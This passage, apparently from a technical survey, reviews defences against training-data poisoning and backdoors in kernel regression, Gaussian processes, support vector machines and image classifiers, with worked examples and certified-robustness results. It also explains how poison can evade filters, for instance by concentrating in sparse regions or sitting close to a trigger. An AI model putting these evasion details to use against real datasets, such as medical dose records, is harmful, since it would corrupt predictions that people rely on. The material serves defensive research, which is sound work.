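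A more basic problem is that flexible kernels fit a false label closely where clean data are sparse. With σ² = 0.1, a poison point's training error is 91% of the gap between its label and the prediction from the other points if it shares its input with ten clean points, but only 9% if it is far from all other data. Trim is therefore most likely to keep the false labels that most affect nearby predictions.

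A user could instead predict each label from all the others. The error at a single poison point is then the full gap between its label and the prediction from the clean data, but an attacker can shrink that error by adding copies of the point. In the worked example, the clean label is −1 at 0 and the poison label is +1 at 1. If the attacker adds the poison point twice, the prediction for each copy is within 0.20 of its label, while the prediction for the clean point is off by 1.58, so this filter would delete the clean point.

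### Checking influence and neighbours

Weerasinghe and colleagues designed BIG-LID for poisoned points that lie close to real data. It doesn't require an estimate of the fraction of points that are poisoned, and it reduces the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them.

BIG-LID first calculates how much a small change in each training point would affect the error on a validation set, and keeps the most influential points for further checks. Many of these are harmless. This step is meant to produce a group with roughly equal numbers of poisoned and clean points, because the next step works poorly when poisoned points are rare.

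It then measures the local intrinsic dimensionality of each point from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to its k nearest neighbours in a sample of the data:

LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_max)]⁻¹.

The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away, as they are for a point outside the main body of data. With neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If the point were ten units further from each neighbour, the distances would be 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the estimate would be 8.5.

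Among the influential points, the logarithms of these values form two overlapping bell curves, one mostly clean and one mostly poisoned. BIG-LID fits both curves, adds the points that probably belong to the curve with higher values to a list of suspects, retrains with low weights on the suspects, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the model with the lowest validation error. After 80 rounds, only a little over half of the suspects were poisoned. With so many clean points on the list, deleting the suspects raised the error overall, so Weerasinghe and colleagues gave them low weights instead.

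Weerasinghe and colleagues tested BIG-LID on three datasets, using nonlinear ridge regression. With no defence, 10% poison raised the mean squared error by 7% to 29%. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the appliance-energy and house-price data at up to 6% poison. Trim and two classical robust methods, including Huber regression, usually did worse than no defence. They think Trim failed because it deleted too many genuine points. They also recommend BIG-LID for support vector regression, but report no results for that combination.

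In another test, the attacker knew about BIG-LID and subtracted the poison points' total dimensionality, multiplied by a constant a, from the attack's objective. With 10% poison, the error rose by less than 1% on all three datasets. The paper's explanation is that a point's nearest neighbours change as it moves, so the gradient keeps pointing the wrong way.

This is weak evidence of safety. An attack that fails because its gradients are misleading may succeed with a method that doesn't use gradients, such as choosing from a list of real records. The results also depend on a, which the paper doesn't report. If a is large, the attacker gives up nearly all the damage to stay concealed. The validation set was also clean in every test, and many users can't guarantee a clean one.

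### Rejecting labels outside the error bars

Poison points designed to look ordinary can pass these filters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found in 2026 that filtering sometimes makes the model worse.

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits Bayesian linear regression to all the data and learns the noise level along with the weights. It then measures how many standard deviations each label lies from its prediction. Labels beyond an inner limit are meant for a person to inspect, and those beyond an outer limit are rejected, although the experiments rejected both groups. The limits are the same for every dataset and poison rate, so the user does not need to guess the rate or have a trusted set of clean data.

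BayesClean differs from Trim in that it learns the noise level. Poison usually raises this level, which widens the limits and keeps clean points from being rejected. Trim must discard a fixed number of points, and once enough poison has pulled the fit towards itself, the clean points have the larger errors and are discarded instead. In an artificial example, Trim began to miss poison at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poison points, while BayesClean still removed the poison at 30%.

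The results were similar for linear regression on four real datasets. Trim and two comparable defences worked well at low poison rates but badly at high ones. BayesClean was competitive at low rates and better than most defences once the rate passed 20% to 30%, including against attacks designed to avoid detection. A defence that had a small trusted dataset also did well on three of the four datasets. When neural networks were trained on the filtered data, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but in some settings the network still did worse than with no defence.

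The advantage at high poisoning rates is irrelevant for a single dishonest contributor with 2% of the data, but it matters more for networks of identical sensors, where one flaw could expose a third of the readings.

Nobody seems to have tested BayesClean with a nonlinear kernel, and the worked example suggests that it would be much less effective there. A Gaussian kernel can bend its predictions towards a single false label, which a linear model with a few weights can't do. After the attack, the poison label is 0.20 from its prediction, and the standard deviation for a label there is 0.43, so the false label falls well inside any sensible limit. A user could filter with the linear model, then train a kernel regressor on the remaining points, but this risks deleting genuine points that don't lie near a straight line, and those points are the reason for using a kernel.

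### Gaussian processes that discount extreme labels

Filters screen each point before the final fit, while a robust Gaussian process keeps all the points and limits how much each label can affect the fit.

Altamirano and colleagues measure the effect of a label with the posterior influence function. They replace one label y with a corrupted value y′, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the old and new posteriors. For an ordinary Gaussian process it is

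influence = C(y − y′)²,

where C doesn't depend on y′. With fixed settings, a label changes only the posterior mean, and it does so in proportion to its size, so the influence grows without limit.

Their robust version gives each label its own noise variance,

σ²(1 + (yᵢ − m(xᵢ))²/c²),

where m is the prior mean, the prediction before seeing any data, and c is a threshold. A label at distance c from the prior mean gets twice the usual noise, and one at distance 3c gets ten times as much. There is also a small correction to the label itself, but the noise provides most of the robustness. The posterior still has an exact formula, which is what "conjugate" means in the method's name, robust and conjugate Gaussian process. Altamirano and colleagues prove that the influence of a single label now stays below a fixed limit.

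The next table shows the effect for one label far from all other data, with a prior mean of 0, σ² = 0.1 and c = 1. It leaves out the correction, which moves the label by at most 0.1.

| Label | Standard prediction at that input | Robust prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 0.10 |

An extreme label has almost no effect on the prediction, but an attacker who knows the method could still move the prediction by 1.5 by choosing a label of about 3.3, which has the largest effect.

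An attacker can also manipulate the threshold. By default, c is set so that 95% of the labels fall within that distance of the prior mean. If the attacker controls 10% of the labels and sets them all to 10, c becomes 10. A label of 10 then gets only double the noise, and the prediction in the example rises to 8.3.

Altamirano and colleagues tested the method with 10% of the training labels corrupted at random. The table gives mean absolute errors for the case where every corruption lowered the label. Student-t is an older robust method that assumes extreme noise values are frequent and has to be computed approximately.

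| Dataset | Standard, clean labels | Standard, corrupted | Robust and conjugate, corrupted | Student-t, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Boston house prices | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Building energy | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The robust method always beat the standard one, but on the three real datasets it left well over half of the added error. When the corruptions went in both directions, Student-t did better than the robust method on all three. With clean labels, the robust method was as accurate as the standard one. It was also fast, taking 4.6 seconds on the energy data compared with 34 for Student-t. In sequential searches with one reading in five corrupted at random, it found good inputs more reliably than the standard model, but these corruptions were not designed to steer the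 search towards a target.

Later work focused on the prior mean. Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes*, give an example from April 2013, when a false report of explosions at the White House briefly sent the Dow Jones index down. They used the average of two days' prices as the prior mean, which happened to match the prices during the crash. The robust model therefore gave more weight to the crash prices than to the normal ones, and it fit worse than the standard model.

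Their solution is to process the data in time order. The method compares each new label with the model's prediction from earlier data, and sets the threshold c to the standard deviation of that prediction, including noise. This removes the need to guess the share of outliers. In a test on temperatures from 571 places in the UK, with clusters of false readings added in November, the method's root mean square error for that month was 0.79, against 3.30 for the standard model. For the December forecast, its error was 1.38, against 3.84 for the standard model.

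Majal and Chughtai (2026), in *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling*, estimate a separate noise level for every label. Their method alternates between fitting the function and raising the noise level for labels that are far from the fit. They corrupted up to 80% of the labels in training sets of 100 points. On artificial data, their method had the lowest error at most corruption rates among the methods that weren't given information about which labels were false. But it took 336 seconds to fit 1,000 points, compared with 63 for the robust and conjugate Gaussian process and 15 for a standard one.

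When a model predicts several related quantities, a false label for one also moves its predictions for the others. Suppose two quantities each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.8 and σ² = 0.1. With no clean data nearby, a false label for the first quantity moves the prediction for the second by 73% of the gap between that label and the model's earlier prediction for the first. In *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Rooijakkers, Rønneberg and colleagues (2026) extend the weighting to this case and prove that it limits the effect of an extreme label on every output. Their motivating example is a drug experiment in which one bad measurement distorts the predicted survival of cancer cells.

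### A believable wrong label in a sparse region

These methods are built for extreme labels, and their tests used random corruption. A poisoned warfarin record could instead assign an ordinary dose to an unusual patient who needs a very high one. Because the false label is close to the average dose, weights centred on a constant prior mean would give this record more influence than an honest record from a similar patient.

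Comparing labels with a local prediction, as Laplante and colleagues do, is better in principle, but in a sparse region the local prediction is uncertain, so the threshold is wide. In the worked example, if the poison label of +1 arrives after the clean label of −1, the clean model predicts −0.55 at the poison input, with a standard deviation of 0.87 for a label there. The false label is therefore only 1.8 standard deviations from the prediction, and its noise variance rises from 0.1 to 0.41.

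The next table compares this with a dense region where twenty clean points share the poison input and the surprise is the same. Both rows again leave out the small label correction.

| Clean data near the poison | Change at the poison input, standard model | Change, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| One point, one length scale away | 1.35 | 0.96 |
| Twenty points at the same input | 0.074 | 0.003 |

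The weighting cuts the damage by a factor of about 23 in the dense region, where there was little damage to begin with. In the sparse region it cuts the damage by less than a third, and the prediction still changes sign.

Better weighting can't fully solve this. The clean and poison points in the example are mirror images, so any method that treats labels symmetrically and judges them by how badly they fit must give both points the same weight. Processing the data in order breaks the tie, but only by favouring whichever label came first. To tell which point is poisoned, the user needs outside information, such as a trusted measurement nearby or a reason to distrust the contributor.

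### Looking for steep slopes

Backdoors allow a different kind of check, because a backdoored model's prediction may change sharply as the trigger appears. Granziol studies this through the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. For squared loss, one part of this matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖∇f‖², the squared norm of the prediction's gradient with respect to the input. A defender could look for unusually large values of ‖∇f‖².

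For a tight cluster of poison points at ζ and a triggered input x₀, Granziol derives

‖∇f(x₀)‖² = R × (Δf(x₀))², where R = ‖∇k(x₀, ζ)‖² / k(x₀, ζ)².

The trace grows with the square of the backdoor's effect, which should help the defender, but R depends on the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, R equals r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between x₀ and ζ. As the trigger and the poison get closer, R falls to zero while the effect stays large, because a Gaussian is flat at its peak.

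For example, with nλ = 1 and ℓ = 1, twenty copies of a poison point labelled +1, placed one length scale from the triggered input, change its prediction by 0.58 and leave a squared slope of 0.33. At a fifth of a length scale, they change it by 0.93 and leave a squared slope of only 0.035. A linear kernel has no flat top, so the attacker can't hide the poison this way. The Laplace kernel also prevents this because its R is 1/ℓ² at any distance above zero, though its sharp peak puts it outside Granziol's theory.

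The derivation makes the same assumption as his formula for the backdoor's effect, that interactions with clean points are negligible at the trigger. This assumption fails in the worked example. By the one-point formula, the change in the prediction is proportional to the posterior covariance c(xₚ, x), not the plain kernel, and the clean point at 0 gives this covariance a slope of 0.33 at the poison point. Dividing that slope by the resistance of 0.766 and multiplying by the surprise of 1.551 gives a slope of 0.68 for the change in the prediction.

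The clean model already has a slope of 0.55 there, in the same direction, so the poisoned model's slope is 1.23 and the squared slope rises from 0.30 to 1.51. Granziol's formula predicts no trace because the trigger and the poison coincide exactly. This is correct for isolated poison, but an attacker who places poison near contradictory clean data may leave a clear trace.

The formula also leaves out part of the curvature, which is (f − y) times the second derivative of f. At the top of a Gaussian bump, this second derivative is −Δf/ℓ². With twenty copies and an exact match, the prediction is 0.95. The omitted part is then only 0.05 if the defender labels the input +1, as the attacker did, but about −1.9 if the defender uses the true label of −1. A test based on slopes, or one run on the attacker's labels, would therefore miss the backdoor. Someone who had correctly labelled triggered inputs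 could detect it from the full curvature, but would hardly need the test.

Granziol tested the idea on 110-layer neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an L-shaped mark as the trigger. He averaged the input Hessian over the data and compared its top eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curves most, with the mark. As the share of poisoned data rose, the backdoor began to work before the eigenvector noticeably matched the mark, so the comparison missed successful attacks over a range of poison shares.

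A real defender doesn't know the trigger and would have to view the eigenvector as an image. With strong enough poison, this sometimes revealed a noisy copy of the L in the right place, but random cropping and flipping during training made the copy appear elsewhere. The test also detected a warping of the whole image that people can barely see, which appeared as a grid pattern when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned. In some runs the trigger matched the second or third eigenvector better than the first, so a defender who checks only the first can miss it.

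### Penalising steep predictions

The same theory suggests a defence that doesn't depend on finding the poison. Granziol adds a penalty to the training objective,

average loss + (κ/2) × average ‖∇ₓL‖²,

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A larger κ forces the model to respond less sharply to small changes in its input. For kernel regression, he argues that the penalty lowers the model's effective number of free parameters and raises its training error. Some loss of accuracy is therefore the price of the protection. For a linear kernel, the penalty amounts to a larger ridge term.

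For a Gaussian kernel, he likens the penalty to a longer length scale, and says this makes poison close to the trigger harder to hide. That seems backwards, because poison can be hidden only when r is small compared with ℓ, which is easier to achieve as ℓ grows. Any benefit must come from weakening the backdoor, since the penalty would make whatever remained of it harder to detect.

To see the trade-off in the worked example, suppose the user adds the sum of the squared slopes of f at the training points, with a weight of 1, to the sum of squared errors.

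| Test input | Clean prediction | Poisoned, no penalty | Poisoned, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the clean point | −0.91 | −0.80 | −0.37 |
| 1, the poison point | −0.55 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The penalty doesn't change the clean model here, because that model's slope at its only training point is already zero. After poisoning, the penalty reduces the change at the poison point from 1.35 to 0.92, but increases the change at the clean point from 0.11 to 0.54. The model can no longer switch quickly between two contradictory labels, so it fits both less closely. This may be a good tradeoff against a backdoor, which relies on a sharp response to a small trigger, but it is a poor one when the main goal is to keep predictions accurate next to a false record.

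In the deep networks, the penalty worked only with a trade-off. The next table shows Granziol's results with 2% poison and random cropping and flipping of the images. He found that cropping and flipping did little alone but helped considerably when combined with the penalty.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
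| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs (passes through the training data), the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for longer recovered most of that accuracy, but the backdoor also returned.

Granziol sees some improvement in the trade-off from longer training, and the table supports a small one. At an attack success rate of 82%, accuracy rises from 80.9% to 82.3%, but at about 71%, accuracy is 79% either way, so training five times as long brought no improvement there. He also describes the combined defence as producing the first networks "immune to data poisoning", which is hard to reconcile with a success rate that climbs from 6.6% to 70.7% when the user trains for longer. These networks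 were classifiers trained with a different loss, so the figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy a kernel regressor would have to give up.

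## Proving limits on the damage

Researchers tested the defences above against particular attacks, and a different attack might get past them. A proof can cover every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has tried. Some proofs bound a method's error over all inputs as the dataset grows, and others certify that no attack within the budget can change a single given prediction.

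### Local averaging with corrupted labels

Zhao and Wan prove limits of the first kind for local averaging. Their attacker can change up to q of the N training labels, and a single extreme label can ruin an ordinary local average.

Their replacement predicts the value s, between −M and M, that minimises

Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) φ(yᵢ − s).

M is a known bound on the true function, and φ is the Huber loss, which equals u² when the error u has size at most T and 2T|u| − T² when it is larger. As in Huber regression, this loss limits how much an extreme label can influence the fit.

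Suppose a neighbourhood holds ten equally weighted labels, nine of them 0 and one a false 100. The average is 10. With T = 1, the Huber estimate is 0.11, and it would still be 0.11 if the false label were a million. But if six of the ten labels are 100, the estimate is 99.3, or M if M is lower.

The attacker therefore does best by concentrating false labels in a small region. Zhao and Wan illustrate this with 10,000 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where each prediction uses the roughly 1,000 examples within 0.05. With 500 false labels split between two places, about a quarter of the labels there are false, and the estimate stays close to the truth. With 2,000 false labels, they outnumber the clean ones in both places, and the estimate has a spike at each.

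Using a wider neighbourhood would reduce the effect of the poisoned points, but it would also blur the estimated function everywhere else. Zhao and Wan instead assume that the true function is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. They replace the Huber estimate with the Lipschitz function that has the smallest total absolute difference from it. A narrow spike changes faster than L allows, so the corrected function cuts it off and follows the estimates on either side. They use absolute differences because squared differences would pull the corrected function towards the spike.

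### The best that any method can do

Zhao and Wan also prove that no method can guarantee a mean squared error below

(q/N)^((d+2)/(d+1)) + N^(−2/(d+2)),

up to a constant factor, where d is the number of features. The second term is the unavoidable error from noise in clean data, and the first comes from poisoning.

The first term comes from the largest bump in the function that an attacker can fake or hide. A Lipschitz function can have a bump of height r and width r, which covers about Nr^d training points. Because labels are noisy, they look much alike with and without the bump, so the attacker can make the two cases indistinguishable by altering only a fraction of about r of them. That takes q = Nr^(d+1) labels, so r = (q/N)^(1/(d+1)). A user who guesses wrong has an error of about r over a share r^d of the inputs, which gives a mean squared error of r^(d+2).

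With two features and 10,000 labels, the noise term is 0.01. If the constants are ignored, the poisoning term reaches 0.01 when q/N is 0.01^(3/4), which is about 3%, or 316 labels. The bump would then cover about 1,000 training points, and the attacker would alter roughly a third of them.

Far fewer poisoned labels are enough to damage the prediction at the worst input. The corresponding limit is (q/N)^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2)). With two features, the first term, which comes from poisoning, equals the second at 10 labels. The table shows both calculations for other numbers of features.

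| Features | Mean squared error from noise | False labels needed to match it | False labels needed at the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 167 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 316 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.22 | about 2,400 | 2 |

The large figure for average error with ten features isn't reassuring, because clean data already leave so much error that the attacker needs a lot of poison to match it.

The corrected estimator reaches the limit on average error to within factors of ln N, which is about 9 here, so these thresholds are rough. With a suitable bandwidth, the Huber estimate alone nearly reaches the limit on error at the worst input, but its average error is too high when q is large.

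The proofs assume that no part of the input space is sparse. If the data density can approach zero, Zhao and Wan can give no useful guarantee at the worst input, because an attacker can take over a region with few examples. The guarantees therefore leave out patients with rare combinations of features, who are the most exposed. The proofs also require a kernel that is zero outside the neighbourhood and well above zero inside it, which rules out the Gaussian and Laplace kernels.

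Zhao and Wan tested the methods on artificial data with one and two features, 10,000 training points and up to 5,000 false labels of 10 or −10. The true function stayed between −2 and 2. They averaged 1,000 runs for each result:

- Ordinary local averaging failed under all the attacks.
- Taking the median of 20 separate local averages was no better.
- Trimming the highest and lowest labels worked when a small number of false labels were scattered at random, but not otherwise.
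- The Huber estimate worked well against scattered false labels and only slightly better than ordinary averaging against concentrated ones.
- The corrected estimate worked well in every case.

Zhao and Wan used a threshold of T = 1 in these experiments, so they didn't test the theorem's own settings, which require T to be at least 16 ln N for this noise, or about 147. With false labels of only ±10, a threshold that high would make the Huber estimate an ordinary average. Zhao and Wan say that users can choose a smaller threshold than the proof needs.

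The correction is also hard to use with many features, because it adjusts the function on a grid. The grid had 400 points for two features, and at the same spacing it would need about ten trillion for ten features.

### Smoothing splines and kernel ridge regression

Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, study a method closer to kernel ridge regression. A smoothing spline fits a function of one feature by minimising

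(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

The penalty is on curvature, and each prediction is again a weighted sum of the labels. The attacker can rewrite q labels but must keep them between −M and M. Moradi and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most of the order of

λ ∫ f″² + s²/(nλ^(1/4)) + q²(M² + s²)/(n²λ^(1/2)),

where f is the true function and s² is the noise variance. The three terms come from oversmoothing, noise and poison. Raising λ reduces the damage from poison but blurs the function more, and the best λ depends on q, which a real user would have to guess.

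If the number of false labels, q, grows more slowly than the number of examples, n, the right smoothing parameter λ makes the error vanish as the dataset grows. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels, no method can make the error vanish. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the spline provably keeps its clean-data convergence rate with up to about 40 false labels. In the lower limit on any method's error, (q/n)³ + n^(−4/5), the poisoning term becomes the larger one only above about 860 false labels. Between 40 and 860, the proofs leave open whether another method could do better.

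In simulations with the function x sin x, the false labels were set to the maximum of 10 and placed either at random or together in the middle. In both cases, the error fell at about the rate given by the upper bound.

Moradi and colleagues find the spline's robustness surprising and contrast it with the fragility of local averaging. Much of that contrast comes from the limit on the size of labels. Without it, one large enough false label would ruin a spline too, since the label's effect on the fit is proportional to its size. With the limit, a local average also recovers as the data grow, provided that the poisoned share of every neighbourhood shrinks to zero.

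An attacker who replaces whole examples, inputs included, is harder to analyse. Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, let the attacker inspect the clean data and replace a share ε of it. If the noise is not heavy-tailed, the lowest achievable squared error from poisoning is between about ε² and ε² ln²(e/ε). With 2% poison, these bounds are 0.0004 and 0.0097, ignoring constants. If the noise is known only to have a finite variance, the error is of order ε, or 0.02.

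For small ε, the first result is better than Zhao and Wan's ε^(4/3) for two features, even though the attacker can change more. This is probably because Li and Neykov require the difference between any two functions under consideration to be well spread over the data, which seems to rule out the narrow bumps that a concentrated attack exploits. Their result is therefore little help to someone worried about one sparse region.

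*On the Robustness of Kernel Ridge Regression Using the Cauchy Loss Function* (Wen, Betken and Koolen, 2025) replaces the squared loss in kernel ridge regression with b² ln(1 + u²/b²), where u is the error and b is a scale. A label influences the fit most when the size of its error equals b, and less as the error grows beyond that. The method provably achieves a nearly optimal error rate even when the noise has no finite mean. But the proof assumes that the noise is random, symmetric around zero and unrelated to the input. An attacker who raises every label in one region violates these assumptions, so the result does not guarantee protection against poisoning.

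### Turning an attack into one solvable program

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduces QPCert, a certificate that can show whether a particular prediction is safe, which none of these rates can do. It works for support vector machines with any kernel, given limits on how far the kernel values can move.

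A support vector machine gives each training point a coefficient αᵢ between 0 and a maximum C, and predicts the sign of Σᵢ yᵢαᵢk(x, xᵢ). To certify a prediction, the defender looks for the attack that lowers the score of the current class the most. This is a bilevel problem, because every change to the data changes the coefficients. QPCert removes the inner problem in three steps:

1. It replaces training with the equations that hold at the trained optimum. Two yes-or-no variables per training point record whether its coefficient is 0, C or in between.
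2. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each kernel entry could take under the attack.
3. It replaces each product of an unknown coefficient and an unknown kernel value with a new variable, limited by those lowest and highest values.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be 0 or 1. Standard software can solve small programs of this kind to a guaranteed optimum. If the lowest possible score is positive, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

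The attacker in QPCert can change features but cannot change labels or add points. The user lists the training points known to be clean, and the attacker can move each of the others by up to a distance δ. To cover backdoors, the user also lets the attacker move the test input.

QPCert can fail to certify a safe prediction because it limits each kernel entry separately. Suppose two clean points are at 0 and 2, and the attacker can move a third point, at 1, by up to 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, moving the third point left raises its similarity to the point at 0 from 0.61 to 0.67, and moving it right does the same for the point at 2. The third point can't move both ways, but QPCert allows both similarities to rise at once.

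Gosch and colleagues measured this gap by running a gradient attack on the same models. For small δ, the attack succeeded on nearly every prediction that QPCert could not certify. For larger δ, many predictions were neither certified nor successfully attacked. They tested neural tangent kernels of graph networks, which classify items such as research papers using both their text and the links between them. QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled example.

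### Exact certificates for flipped labels

Label flips are easier to certify exactly because they don't change the kernel. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use the same equations for the trained optimum, but the unknown products now combine a coefficient between 0 and C with a label of −1 or +1. Linear inequalities can describe such a product z = αỹ with no approximation:

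−α ≤ z ≤ α

α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α.

These constraints force z to equal α if ỹ = 1 and −α if ỹ = −1, so the program's answer is exact. A positive minimum proves that the prediction is safe. If the minimum is negative, the solution includes a set of flips that changes the prediction. The method needs three yes-or-no variables per training label and handles at most a few hundred labels.

Certified accuracy is the share of test items that a model classifies correctly and that no attack within a set budget can make it misclassify. The tests on Cora-MLb, a set of research papers in two classes, used 20 training labels. When the attacker could flip one label, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the best graph kernel and 22.7% for the kernel of a plain network that ignores links between papers.

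Those figures apply to an attacker who can choose different flips for each test item. An attacker who wants to cause errors across the whole test set has to choose one set of flips for all the items, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated the share of predictions that stay the same under the worst single set.

| Kernel | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
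| Linear version of the same network | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Plain network, no links | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

With four flips, no prediction from any of the kernels was certifiably safe against an attack aimed at that prediction. But for every graph kernel in the comparison, more than 40% of predictions survived the worst attack on all of them together. The first result is relevant to a patient whom someone might target, and the second to a hospital's overall error rate.

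### Counting flips in kernel regression

Kernel regression doesn't need such a program, because its weights don't depend on the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the minimum number of label flips quickly.

With labels of −1 and +1, the prediction is the sum of contributions wᵢ(x)yᵢ. Let aᵢ be these contributions, with all signs reversed if the prediction is negative, so that a positive aᵢ supports the current class. Let S be the total of all the aᵢ. Flipping label i turns aᵢ into −aᵢ and lowers the total by 2aᵢ, so the predicted class changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2.

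The attacker should therefore flip the largest contributions first. If the k − 1 largest add up to no more than S/2, no other set of k − 1 can do better, so k is the minimum number of flips. Once the weights are known, the defender only has to sort the contributions and add them up.

Suppose the training labels contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 to a prediction. The total is 0.9, so to reverse its sign the attacker must flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 0.45. Flipping the first label is enough, since it changes the total to −0.1. If the same total came from ten contributions of 0.09, the attacker would need six flips. In general, a prediction at an isolated training point can depend on one label, while reversing a prediction inside a cluster of 21 identical points with the same label takes eleven flips.

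The earlier limit for numerical labels between 0 and 1 becomes exact when the same argument takes the current labels into account. Changing label i can raise the prediction by at most wᵢ(1 − yᵢ) when the weight is positive, or |wᵢ|yᵢ when it is negative. The largest rise from q changes is the sum of the q largest of these amounts, which a hospital could calculate for every patient. In the two-point example, the weights at x = −1 are 0.69 and −0.26. If the labels are 0.3 and 0.6, the prediction is 0.05, and one false label can raise it by at most 0.48 or, by a similar calculation, lower it by at most 0.21.

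A defender can use the certificate without clean labels. If flipping up to five of the received labels can't change a prediction, and the attacker flipped no more than five, then the original labels would have given the same class.

With several classes, the defender compares the winning class with each rival in turn, ranking labels by how much changing each one would narrow the gap and counting how many changes would close it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the smallest of these counts is again exact.

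The method also covers support vector machines if C is very small. When C times the sum of |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over j is at most 1 for every training point i, all the coefficients equal C for any labels. The prediction is then the sign of Σᵢ yᵢk(x, xᵢ). With a nonnegative kernel, local averaging would choose the same class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive on CIFAR-10 with C this small.

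### How many flips the models withstand

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested neural tangent kernels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They applied the kernels to features from networks trained on the images without labels. For CIFAR-10, the network that defined the kernel had no nonlinear step, so the kernel was essentially linear in those features.

Inverting the kernel matrix for a full training set of 50,000 images or more takes a lot of computation, so for kernel regression Mohgaonkar and colleagues split each set into parts, trained one model on each part and took a majority vote. Earlier certificates for such votes assume that one flipped label can change any model's vote. The researchers instead calculated how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then found the fewest flips that could overturn the majority. The table gives the number of flips that half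 of the correctly classified test images can withstand.

| Dataset | Ridge setting λ | Models in the vote | Flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 82 |

The best CIFAR-10 figure is about 0.4% of the training labels. Using fewer models, each trained on more data, worked better here because strong smoothing bases each prediction on many labels. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flipped labels could change each model's predictions, and splitting the data further helped.

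Two tests used a single model trained on all the data. In telling handwritten ones from sevens, kernel regression with λ = 0.1 still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where that of the best voting method had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a support vector machine with a small C had some certified predictions with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total, while the earlier voting method certified none beyond 500.

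### Why a similar question is hard for linear classifiers

The minimum number of flips is easy to find for kernel regression, but *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding it is NP-complete for linear classifiers.

The two results address different problems. Gupta and colleagues ask how many labels must change before some linear classifier fits all the new labels and gives the test point the attacker's chosen class. They don't assume a particular training method, so choosing the classifier is part of the problem, whereas kernel regression with fixed settings produces only one model for each set of labels.

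The proof uses a known hard problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. It creates one example labelled −1 for each point and one labelled +1 for each link. The test input is chosen so that it can get the attacker's class only if every link whose label is not flipped has at least one end whose label is. Flipping a link's label never reduces the number of flips needed, so the minimum number of flips equals the size of the smallest set.

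Gupta and colleagues instead calculate lower and upper limits. In one case from a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, relabelling two zeros as fours was enough to allow a linear classifier that mistakes another zero for a four, though a real learner wouldn't necessarily choose that classifier. Even when many flips are needed to allow such a classifier, ridge regression might change its prediction after fewer, because it doesn't have to fit every label.

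### Refitted settings, added points and finite networks

The greedy count is exact only if the kernel, length scale and ridge term stay fixed. If the user refits them to the poisoned labels, the weights change too, and a prediction certified as safe may not be. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose their models' settings by cross-validation on the training labels, then treated those settings as fixed when certifying. Choosing the settings on trusted data avoids this problem.

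None of these certificates covers an attacker who adds records with freely chosen features, as a dishonest contributor to a medical dataset could. For kernel ridge regression with fixed settings, the formula for several added points gives a simple limit. If m new points each have a surprise of at most R, the prediction at x changes by at most

√c(x, x) × R√m / (2σ).

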